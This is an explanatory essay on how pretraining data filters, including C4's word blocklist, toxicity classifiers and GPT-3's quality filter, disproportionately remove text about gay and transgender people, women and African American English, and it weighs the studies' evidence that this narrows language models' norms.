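# Pretraining data filtering as a source of exclusionary norms in language models

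## What filters do to a training corpus, and what an exclusionary norm is

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a pretraining corpus, a body of text too large for anyone to read. Most of that text comes from the open web, and developers use automatic filters to discard most of what they collect before training starts. Hardly anyone objects to filtering in principle, because a raw scrape of the web is full of menus, error messages, spam and pornography.

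Critics argue that the filters discard text by and about some groups, such as gay people or speakers of African American English (AAE), more often than other text, and that a model trained on the remaining text learns a narrower idea of what is normal. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the filters work and a definition of "normal" precise enough to test.

### From a web scrape to a corpus

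Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. Each crawl contains about three billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The standard example of a filtered corpus is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers filtered it from the April 2019 crawl and used it to train a model named T5. Raffel and colleagues (2019) list the filtering rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*.

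For one of its filters, the C4 team used a small program to estimate the probability that each page was in English, then dropped every page that scored below 0.99.

Several more filters concern the form of the text. The team kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose. When the same three sentences appeared more than once, they kept one copy. These rules don't depend on topic or offensiveness, but poems and chat logs without full stops fail them, as do menus.

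Then comes the blocklist, a public list of about 400 "bad" words. If a page contains any one of them, the whole page goes.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 at three stages of filtering:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Detected English, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
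| Every filter including the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

The rules on form and the removal of duplicates together cut about 86 percent of the tokens. The blocklist then removed under 8 percent of the remaining documents but 21 percent of the remaining tokens. The pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with roughly 430 for the pages that stayed. This is expected, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page, and a long page has more chances to contain one.

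Two other kinds of filter are common, though C4 used neither. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for hateful, abusive or obscene content, and developers discard text that scores above a cut-off they choose. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a reference set its developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, so "quality" means similarity to that set. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the definition of quality filters as one way developers' values enter a model.

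Developers filter because it improves their models, at least by their own measures. Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on C4 and on a version without the cleaning rules, which was about eight times larger. The model trained on the larger corpus did worse on all seven of their benchmarks; on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 68.0 against 71.4. But they switched off all the rules except language detection at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the blocklist.

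This basic design is still in use. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on corpus building, describes today's Common Crawl pipelines as sharing largely the same core, with rules on repetition, language and rough quality, usually followed by a trained classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a recent case in unusual detail. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and drew the training mix from those. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, a little over 1 percent of the starting number. This percentage overstates how much distinct text was lost, because two thirds of the documents that passed the early filters were exact copies of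 others.

Few companies are this open about filtering. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found no account of harm filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Recent reports tend to disclose less than older ones. This lack of disclosure is the main reason so much of the evidence concerns C4, a 2019 corpus that outsiders can access.

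### Exclusionary norms, performance gaps and stereotypes

The term "exclusionary norm" comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of risks written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. The catalogue starts from the observation that people express social categories and norms in language, so a model that reproduces the patterns of language reproduces those too. A norm is exclusionary when it leaves out people who live outside it. In the paper's example, a user asks what a family is, and the model answers that it is "a man and a woman who get married and have children". This definition leaves out single parents, unmarried parents, same-sex couples and couples without children. The answer isn't rude, and no toxicity classifier would flag it.

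A phrase can also imply an exclusionary norm. Weidinger and colleagues take two examples from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Women doctors" implies that a doctor is ordinarily a man, and "both genders" implies that there are exactly two.

People often confuse this with two other problems. In AAE, "She been married", with stress on "been", means that she married long ago and is still married.

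- A model that replies "I'm sorry to hear it ended" has misread the dialect. That is a performance gap: the system works less well for these speakers.
- A model that describes the writer as "probably someone who left school early" has attached a trait to a group. That is a stereotype, and the model can produce it after understanding the sentence perfectly.
- A model that answers "The correct English is 'She has been married for a long time'" treats one variety of English as English itself. That is the exclusionary norm. It rests on a language ideology, a usually unspoken belief about which ways of speaking are correct.

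Weidinger and colleagues explicitly distinguish exclusionary norms from performance gaps. Under an exclusionary norm, a system treats a group as an invalid category. A lower score on AAE is therefore not enough to show that a model treats AAE as wrong.

In 2021, the concept was defined more clearly than it was documented. Weidinger and colleagues class the risk as already observed, but most of the cases they list come from other kinds of system: a program that must match the name "Max" to "he" or "she", a photo-cropping tool, and face recognition software. They also acknowledge a trade-off, because a guess that is usually right, such as that "Ludwig" is a man, is often useful.

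Their suggested mechanism complicates the case against filters. Many systems at the time always output the most probable next word. Suppose seven in ten passages about families in a corpus describe a married man and woman with children. A system that always gave the most likely answer would never describe other kinds of family, although they would appear in three answers in ten if it sampled in proportion to the corpus. Filtering out half of the minority passages would not change that system's output, since it already excludes those families. How much a filter matters therefore depends partly on how the finished system picks its words.

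### Text by a group, about a group, and in its language

"Removing a group's text" can mean removing text written by its members, text about them, or text in a language variety associated with them. A gay man's recipe blog is an example of the first, even if it never mentions that he is gay. A court ruling on same-sex marriage is an example of the second, whoever wrote it. A football post in African American English (AAE) is an example of the third, though not every Black American writes AAE and not everyone who writes it is Black.

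A blocklist removes pages that contain listed words, so it disproportionately removes pages on certain topics and pages in language varieties where a listed word is ordinary. Language detectors and quality filters respond to how a page is written. None of these filters has information about who wrote the page, and researchers usually lack it too. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out authors' identities, so they measured dialect and mentions of identities instead.

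The kinds of loss probably also have different effects. What a model learns about families presumably comes from text about families, whoever wrote it. Losing text in African American English seems more likely to widen a performance gap, or to strengthen the impression that edited standard English is the only kind of English.

### How the web narrows before anyone filters it

Bender and colleagues described filtering as the last step in a longer process of building a corpus. They argued that each step favours people who already dominate public speech, so a scrape does not represent everybody just because it is big.

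Internet access is the first source of skew in a training corpus, because it over-represents young people and people in rich countries. Who posts online skews the corpus further. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys have found that 8.8 to 15 percent of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Account removals can also skew the corpus. Bender and colleagues cite ethnographic work on Twitter that recorded cases in which people who had received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs.

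The Reddit figures describe the site's users, who chose the links, not the people who wrote the linked pages. The two groups can differ, since a young man can link to an essay by an old woman. The figures are therefore good evidence about whose taste shaped the corpus but weaker evidence about who wrote the text in it.

The next step is choosing which sites to scrape. People who feel unwelcome on large platforms may set up their own, but a crawler is less likely to find a blog that few others link to. Bender and colleagues cite older adults who write about age discrimination on small blogs. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, later described the mechanism, drawing on interviews with Common Crawl's staff. The crawler ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a score to which every other domain contributes, with a larger contribution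 when fewer links separate the two. Domains with high scores are more likely to enter a crawl and have more of their pages copied. Baack concludes that digitally marginalised communities are less likely to appear. This follows from the method, though he did not measure the size of the effect.

Bender and colleagues point out that the blocklist used to filter C4 consists overwhelmingly of words related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. It includes "twink", slang for a slim, young-looking gay man. Deleting every page that contains the word may well remove pornography, but it also reduces the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves. People in those spaces reclaim slurs and describe their own lives favourably, so the corpus loses favourable descriptions in particular. Bender and colleagues made a similar complaint about GPT-3's quality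 filter, that nobody had measured what else it removed.

They predicted this from reading the list. Dodge and colleagues tested the prediction on C4 later the same year and found that removal was indeed uneven.

Small losses at each step multiply. If a community's text survives each of four steps at four fifths of the rate of everyone else's, it ends up at about 41 percent of the level it would otherwise have. If filtering is one of those steps, it would explain only part of the loss, because a perfectly even filter would raise the figure only to 51 percent.

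### The cost of not filtering

The main reply to the critics is that unfiltered web text also contains abuse of these groups. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 crawl. The detectors flagged 4.0, 5.2 and 6.4 percent of pages, and the paper's samples include insults aimed at Jews, Arabs, Black people and gay people. A quality filter does not reliably remove such text. When Luccioni and Viviano sorted the pages by a commonly used quality score, one detector flagged 5.8 percent of the best third and 5.7 percent of the worst, while another flagged 3.5 percent of the best third and 5.1 percent of the worst.

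A newer Microsoft study, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), estimates that 4.1 percent of pages in Common Crawl and 2.11 percent in C4 are toxic, which suggests that C4's cleaning roughly halved the share of toxic pages. "Toxic" here also covers fraud guides, disinformation and instructions for self-harm, so abuse of particular groups is only part of the total. The labels are also rough. On hand-checked pages, the team's labelling method caught 61 percent of the toxic hate and violence, and 73 percent of the pages it flagged as such were correctly labelled.

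More usefully, they distinguish toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. A page on suicide prevention contains the same keywords as a page that encourages suicide. Topical pages made up 3.4 to 10.6 percent of the corpora they studied, more than toxic pages. A filter that cannot distinguish the two could therefore easily discard more topical pages than toxic ones.

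The reply only partly answers Bender and colleagues. They never proposed training on the raw web, and they themselves complain that GPT-2's training data contained 63,000 documents from Reddit forums that Reddit had banned. They wanted developers to choose deliberately what to include and to collect only as much as they can document. The reply does rule out a simplistic version of the criticism, which counts every deleted page that mentions a minority as a loss to that minority, because some of those pages attack it.

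### Three premises

To get from "developers filter the web" to "filters make models exclusionary", the argument needs three things to be true.

1. **Removal is uneven.** Filters must discard a larger share of some groups' documents, or of documents that mention them, than of others. This share is the removal rate, and anyone with the corpus before and after filtering can estimate it.
2. **Much of what goes is not what developers meant the filter to catch.** If the additional deletions were all abuse or pornography, a high removal rate might do the group a favour. Checking this means reading a sample of the deleted pages.
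3. **A model trained on the rest learns narrower norms.** No audit of a corpus can establish this, since a corpus may lose a great deal of text about a group and still hold plenty. It takes models trained on differently filtered text, and a comparison of what they write.

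## Filters for offensive text: word lists and toxicity classifiers

C4's blocklist comes from Shutterstock, a stock-image company that used it to filter search autocompletion and recommendations. It was not written with language models in mind. In the accompanying notes, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company admits that its choices are subjective and gives the question behind them: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That is a sensible question for a search box, where mistakes do little harm because a user can still type "sex education" even if the box never suggests it. But the C4 team applied the list to web pages and deleted every page that contained a match.

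The team needed some filter. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, they had to work from Common Crawl because they could not use Google's own web scrape, where the company may have had more control over inappropriate content.

### How the word "sex" removes a page about marriage

A Dutch project that trained its own version of T5 published its cleaning script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The script appears to be adapted from C4's. It converts a page to lower case and then looks for any listed word that has a character other than a letter, digit or underscore on each side. "Sex" is on the list, so "same-sex marriage" fails because a hyphen comes before "sex" and a space comes after it, while "Sussex" passes because a letter comes before "sex".

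The filter removes a long court ruling that uses the phrase "same-sex" once, but it can keep an essay that says "gay marriage" throughout. If Google's code follows the same rule, C4 should contain almost no pages with "same-sex". T5's vocabulary of words and word pieces, which Google built from the cleaned corpus, is consistent with this. Dodge and colleagues noticed that it has no entry for "sex", so T5 reads the word as "s" followed by "ex".

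### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the documents that the blocklist had removed and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, and some corresponded to hate speech. Although the list mostly matches sexual words, it evidently removed a great deal of text that was not about sex.

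They then searched for 22 patterns that pick out mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in this case works out as:

PMI = log (removal rate for documents with the term ÷ removal rate for all documents)

A PMI of zero means that the blocklist removes documents containing the term at its usual rate, about 7.6 percent. A positive value means that it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientations had the highest values: "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and also "heterosexual".

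The result for "heterosexual" suggests that the list tends to filter out explicit discussion of sexual orientation in general. But a page about a husband and wife rarely calls them heterosexual, so treating all five words the same way probably harms gay people more. The lower values for race also call for some caution, because the patterns for "black" and "white" match text about paint and laundry too, which weakens any measured link between race and removal.

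The first premise, that removal is uneven, therefore holds for mentions of sexual orientation. The second premise, that much of the removed text is not what developers meant to catch, has weaker support. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and classed 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" ones as "non-offensive or non-sexual". Most of the documents they read were therefore the kind of text the list targets. Pornography sites use both words as labels, which probably accounts for much of the high PMI.

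The sample is small. If they read 50 documents for each word, the true shares could plausibly be from 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and from 24 to 50 percent for "gay". Taken literally, their category also includes hateful pages that aren't sexual, so the harmless share may be even lower.

This doesn't show that the blocklist spares harmless pages, because the share of removed pages that were harmless differs from the share of harmless pages that were removed. Suppose 10,000 pages mention "gay" and the list removes 3,000 of them, of which 36 percent, or 1,080, are harmless. If the remaining 7,000 are all harmless, the list has removed 13 percent of the harmless pages that mention "gay", compared with under 8 percent of pages in general. Critics need to know the share of harmless pages removed, which can't be calculated from the hand-read sample. The losses also fall on particular topics.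 Several of the harmless documents were about same-sex marriage and dating, and a model would need such text to describe families broadly.

### African American English and the blocklist

Dodge and colleagues measured dialect with a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census figures on race. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or an "other" category, and Dodge's team assigned each document to the most likely category. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the AAE documents and 32 percent of the Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2 percent of the White-aligned and 7.2 percent of the "other" documents.

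These figures depend on the accuracy of the classifier, which was trained on tweets but applied here to web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked the classifier in *Data Caricatures*. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 texts that it had labelled as AAE and marked whether each contained identifiable features of the dialect.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which native speakers found AAE features |
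|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right, and it was least accurate where it was most confident. Many of the documents it misclassified were lists of search terms or names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. The table also covers only about 60,000 documents. For most of the documents that the classifier assigned to AAE, AAE was the most likely of the four categories but scored below 0.5, and the annotators didn't check those documents.

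The 42 percent is therefore a removal rate for a mixture of AAE and pages that the dialect classifier mistook for it. But two further results from Deas and colleagues suggest that the bias against AAE is real. Their annotators found genuine AAE more often among the removed texts than among those that stayed, so the mislabelled pages probably don't explain the high rate. They also ran a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as habitual "be" ("He be driving") and the omitted verb in "He at home". All 17 were rarer after the blocklist was applied, and the omitted verb, which had been the most common, became far rarer. This test isn't fully independent, because the dialect classifier still selected the documents, but it detects grammar, whereas the classifier was apparently responding to rappers' names.

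The removed AAE text was partly what the list was meant to catch. The annotators also judged whether texts reinforced stereotypes of AAE speakers and whether a language model could appropriately produce them, and the blocklist removed many texts that failed on one count or the other. But among the AAE texts that stayed in C4, they judged 24.5 percent to be stereotyping and 28.9 percent to be inappropriate for a model to produce. The list missed some of these because they used asterisks or a spelling such as "fuk".

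The stereotype figures are weak evidence, though. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between annotators, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was −0.021 for stereotyping and 0.188 for appropriateness. If three trained native speakers can't agree on which texts demean them, a list of about 400 words is unlikely to sort those texts well. Offensiveness also depends on the speaker. Dodge and colleagues point out that the blocklist includes a reclaimed racial slur that people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

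Most of the scarcity of AAE in C4 arises before the blocklist is applied, through what people publish, what the crawler finds and what C4's other filters discard. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 AAE documents among the 395 million in C4 without the blocklist, and 280,604 among the 365 million with it. The list removed 166,428 AAE documents, or 37 percent, somewhat below the earlier estimate. But AAE made up only 0.11 percent of the corpus without the list, and just under 0.08 percent with it. A list that removed AAE at the same rate as other text would have left its share at 0.11 percent. This comparison can't separate the earlier causes, because both versions of the corpus had already passed the language detector and the rules on punctuation and length.

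Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text at all. One alternative is to list websites instead of words, as in RefinedWeb, the dataset built for the Falcon models. A news report on same-sex marriage then stays in the dataset, because the newspaper's site isn't on the list. By Deas and colleagues' count, AAE makes up 0.12 percent of RefinedWeb, about the same share as in C4 without its blocklist. This is encouraging but weak evidence for site lists, since the two corpora differ in many other ways. A site list's mistakes are also larger, because blocking a site removes everything on it. Blocking an adult site, for example, would also remove a sex worker's essay about housing published there.

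### Why toxicity classifiers make similar mistakes

Developers now commonly use toxicity classifiers as well as word lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found rule-based filters, which include word lists, in the reports on T5, Falcon and Google's Gemma. They found toxicity classifiers in the reports on Gemma, Qwen, Yi-Lightning and OLMo (trained on the Dolma corpus).

A classifier processes a whole sentence, so in principle it can distinguish a court ruling from pornography. But it learns from examples labelled by people, and it picks up their mistakes. Deas and colleagues cite research showing that raters' prejudices lead them to label African American English (AAE) as toxic disproportionately often. A rater who doesn't know the dialect might mark a friendly post as rude because it omits a verb and includes a reclaimed slur. After enough such labels, features of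 AAE correlate with the "toxic" label in the training data, and the classifier learns to use them as evidence of toxicity. It may then give a post about football a higher toxicity score in AAE than in standard English.

Toxicity classifiers can misjudge reclaimed slurs even when the raters are careful. If most training examples containing a slur are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as strong evidence of abuse, and it usually has no information about who is speaking. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) cites studies in which classifiers misjudged slurs that queer people use for themselves and performed worst on text by the communities they were supposed to protect.

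### Mentions of women and men under seven filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several kinds of filters on the same five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. They matched the names of people in the documents to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each person's gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

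| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as model | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
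| Quality filter, OpenWebText as model | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed women's names at roughly two to four times the rate of men's. Perspective, Google's widely used scoring service, removed both at nearly the same rate. Some of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the offensive-text filters removed, but it isn't among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. Other removals are harder to defend. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, a collection of supposed slurs.

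The quality filters reverse the pattern, removing a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. They also remove far more text overall, so they affect the final balance more. Women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2 percent, and the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7 percent. The OpenWebText filter kept 69 percent of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55 percent of all sentences, so the removal of abuse doesn't explain the reversal.

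Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted whole pages, so the table probably understates the effect of a list like C4's in practice. Also, people with Wikidata entries are mostly public figures, so the results are weak evidence of how filters treat text about private individuals, such as a blog post about the writer's sister.

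Different tools also label different text as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore affects which text is removed, perhaps without the developer realizing it.

### Transgender people and the limits of flag rates

The June 2026 audit of four filters by Stranisci and colleagues extended this work from named people to identity words. Its best-known comparison is between mentions of transgender people and mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

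| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT (toxicity) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions more often. These figures do not fully support the audit's conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, including transgender people.

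Stranisci and colleagues also calculated these percentages only among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences in this set that mention transgender people, but that figure doesn't show how likely a sentence mentioning transgender people is to be flagged in the first place.

The difference can change which group the list flags more. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group. If at least one filter flags 100 from each, the Shutterstock list flags about 77 transgender sentences and 49 cisgender ones. If at least one filter flags only 50 of the transgender sentences but still 100 of the cisgender ones, the list flags about 38 and 49, and the disparity reverses. The list probably does over-flag transgender sentences, because it matches words regardless of meaning and discussions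 of transgender people often mention sex in the biological sense, but these rates cannot establish that.

The same caution applies to the audit's finding that two linguistics students, who read 500 sentences, would have kept 88.5 percent of those a filter had flagged. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier hand-read sample, in which most removed documents were sexual or offensive. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the pretraining filters disagreed with guardrails, the models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs once it is in use. Sentences that one system flags and another passes are likely to include many false alarms. The students also judged single sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each against the harm of removing it. They would therefore have kept some sentences that were not harmless, including some advertisements for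 escorts, to preserve sex workers' visibility. They agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.46. The random sample of removed documents, though small, is a better guide to the second premise.

The sentences include examples of false alarms. Dolma's classifier flagged an explanation of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. Students and machines both classified a review that described one character as a "baby dyke" and another as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera, and the students would have kept it.

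Instead of deleting everything a classifier flags, developers can store the score with the text and decide later how to use it. RedPajama-v2, an open collection of Common Crawl text, comes with precomputed filter scores so that its users can set their own cut-offs. It had the highest share of AAE of the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, about 0.18 percent, though with a wide margin of error. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected toxic text in Llama 3's pretraining data, left it in and used the labels at a later stage. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that this data is not public, so outsiders can't check how well the approach worked.

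Tagging postpones the choice of a cut-off but doesn't make the scores fairer. Stranisci and colleagues therefore want developers to publish, with every word list, how often it flags text about each group. The Dolma team did something similar by testing its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English before release.

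## Filters for quality and for English: whose writing is kept

Filters for offensive text remove much less than filters based on how a page is written. *From Data to Device* (2026) documents a pipeline for a German model in which rules on the form of documents discarded 77 percent of the pages that reached them, while the profanity filter discarded less than 1 percent. Quality filters and language detectors can therefore narrow a corpus far more than word lists can.

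### How GPT-3's filter chose pages

The best-studied quality filter is the one OpenAI built for its language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe it in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word on a page and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText (pages linked from Reddit that OpenAI had collected for GPT-2). The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages.

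Nobody had judged those negative examples to be bad, so the classifier learned only which words are more common in the reference set than on the web at large. A plumber's page can score low simply because the web has many such pages and Wikipedia has few.

The score set each page's chance of staying. For every page, the team drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. In the software they used, the draws start at 0 and exceed a value x with probability (1 + x)^−α. The team set α to 9. Replacing x with 1 − score gives:

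chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

A page that scores 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept is 42 percent at a score of 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. Brown and colleagues used a random draw because they wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few unlike the reference set.

Filtering and the removal of near-duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team then favoured the reference texts again during training, by training GPT-3 on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but on less than half of the filtered crawl.

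### School newspapers under the filter

OpenAI did not release the filter, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), using the description and public substitutes for OpenAI's data. Their copy distinguished reference text from random web text with 91.7 percent accuracy. To find out whose writing it scored highly, they used US high school newspapers, because they could match each school's address to census data about the surrounding area. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019.

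A profile of a graduating student who tells younger students to "turn in your dang work" scored 0.001, while a report on the footballer Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign scored 0.99. Under GPT-3's keep rule, the profile would have had a 0.2 percent chance of staying in the data and the report a 91 percent chance.

Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each newspaper and ran a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. These were the statistically significant ones:

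| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 |
| All local adults have a college degree instead of none | +0.059 |
| Public school instead of private | +0.015 |
| Local home values twice as high | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |

The effects are modest, and the whole regression explains 14 percent of the variation between schools (an R² of 0.14). But the keep rule magnifies small differences. If an article from an entirely urban county scores 0.30 and one from an entirely rural county scores 0.231, their chances of being kept are 0.84 and 0.59 percent, so the urban article is about 1.4 times as likely to stay. If the rural school also has an eighth as many students, nearby homes cost an eighth as much, and 15 percent of local adults have degrees instead of 70 percent, the gap in scores grows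 to 0.15 and the urban article is about 2.1 times as likely to stay.

These figures are only illustrations, because the regression predicts a newspaper's average score, but most of what the rule keeps would come from the newspaper's few highest-scoring articles.

Topic affects the score more than place does. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food, other things being equal. An article whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.65 is nearly eight times as likely to be kept. Sports articles scored 25 points higher than food articles. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. The reference texts probably explain some of this, because seven of the ten people mentioned most in English Wikipedia are US presidents, and the biggest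 sources of Reddit-linked pages are news outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

The school regression did not control for topic, so it can't show whether rural students write differently or just write about different things. It also can't cleanly separate place from politics, because the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant once Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote. When they added the racial make-up of schools, the share of Black students had no significant effect. The study is good evidence that the filter's scores vary with class and place, but not that they vary with race.

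### What "high quality" measures

If the filter recognises good writing, uneven scores might be an acceptable price. Gururangan and colleagues compared it with three other standards.

They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site classed as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. A false story about Germany starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

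They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (r = 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those on whether to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05.

Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, scores depended heavily on genre. Poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

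These mismatches show that "quality" is a misleading name for what the filter measures. They don't by themselves make it a bad filter, because removing junk doesn't require detecting truth or literary merit.

Gururangan and colleagues say the quality filter measures a language ideology, such as the belief that a news report is better English than a text message. They claim that any team that picks a reference set adopts such a belief in practice, even if no member holds it consciously. They apply this to their own three standards too, and note that 84 percent of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 have gone to white authors. Some developers accept the argument. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the criteria behind its own filters and those of other model builders "inherently ideological".

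How serious the charge is depends on what the filter was for. If OpenAI wanted text resembling Wikipedia and the news, the filter worked when it gave the student's profile 0.001. But Brown and colleagues say they built it to remove low-quality documents, and by that standard the score looks like a mistake. "Ideology" also fits some findings better than others. The penalty for writing "I" or "you" is plausibly a judgement about language, while the 69-point gap between two TOEFL questions is mostly about subject matter.

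### Which websites pass

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test from school newspapers, a narrow genre, to 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They used those pages to identify the owners' interests, occupations and locations, then ran six quality filters and four language detectors on another page from each site. To compare filters that use different scales, they calculated which groups would lose most if the lowest-scoring tenth of pages were removed, and which would keep most if only the top tenth were kept.

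When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, the rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. An even filter would have removed 10 percent of each group's pages. When set to keep only the top tenth, the GPT-3 filter kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers'. A filter based on Wikipedia alone kept 35 percent of the pages of people who called themselves a "laureate". People who called themselves "momma" or "mama" were among the groups whose pages it removed at the highest rates.

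Much of a home inspector's site is probably advertising, which developers may be glad to exclude. However, Lucy and colleagues found that all five quality filters that rely on a trained model gave lower scores to pages linked to less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was small.

Two further results suggest that quality filters, though uneven, do not always disadvantage the less powerful group. A widely used set of rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations to score higher because they can pay editors. A country's economic output also did not significantly predict its scores. This fits the earlier finding that quality filters removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

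### English that detectors reject

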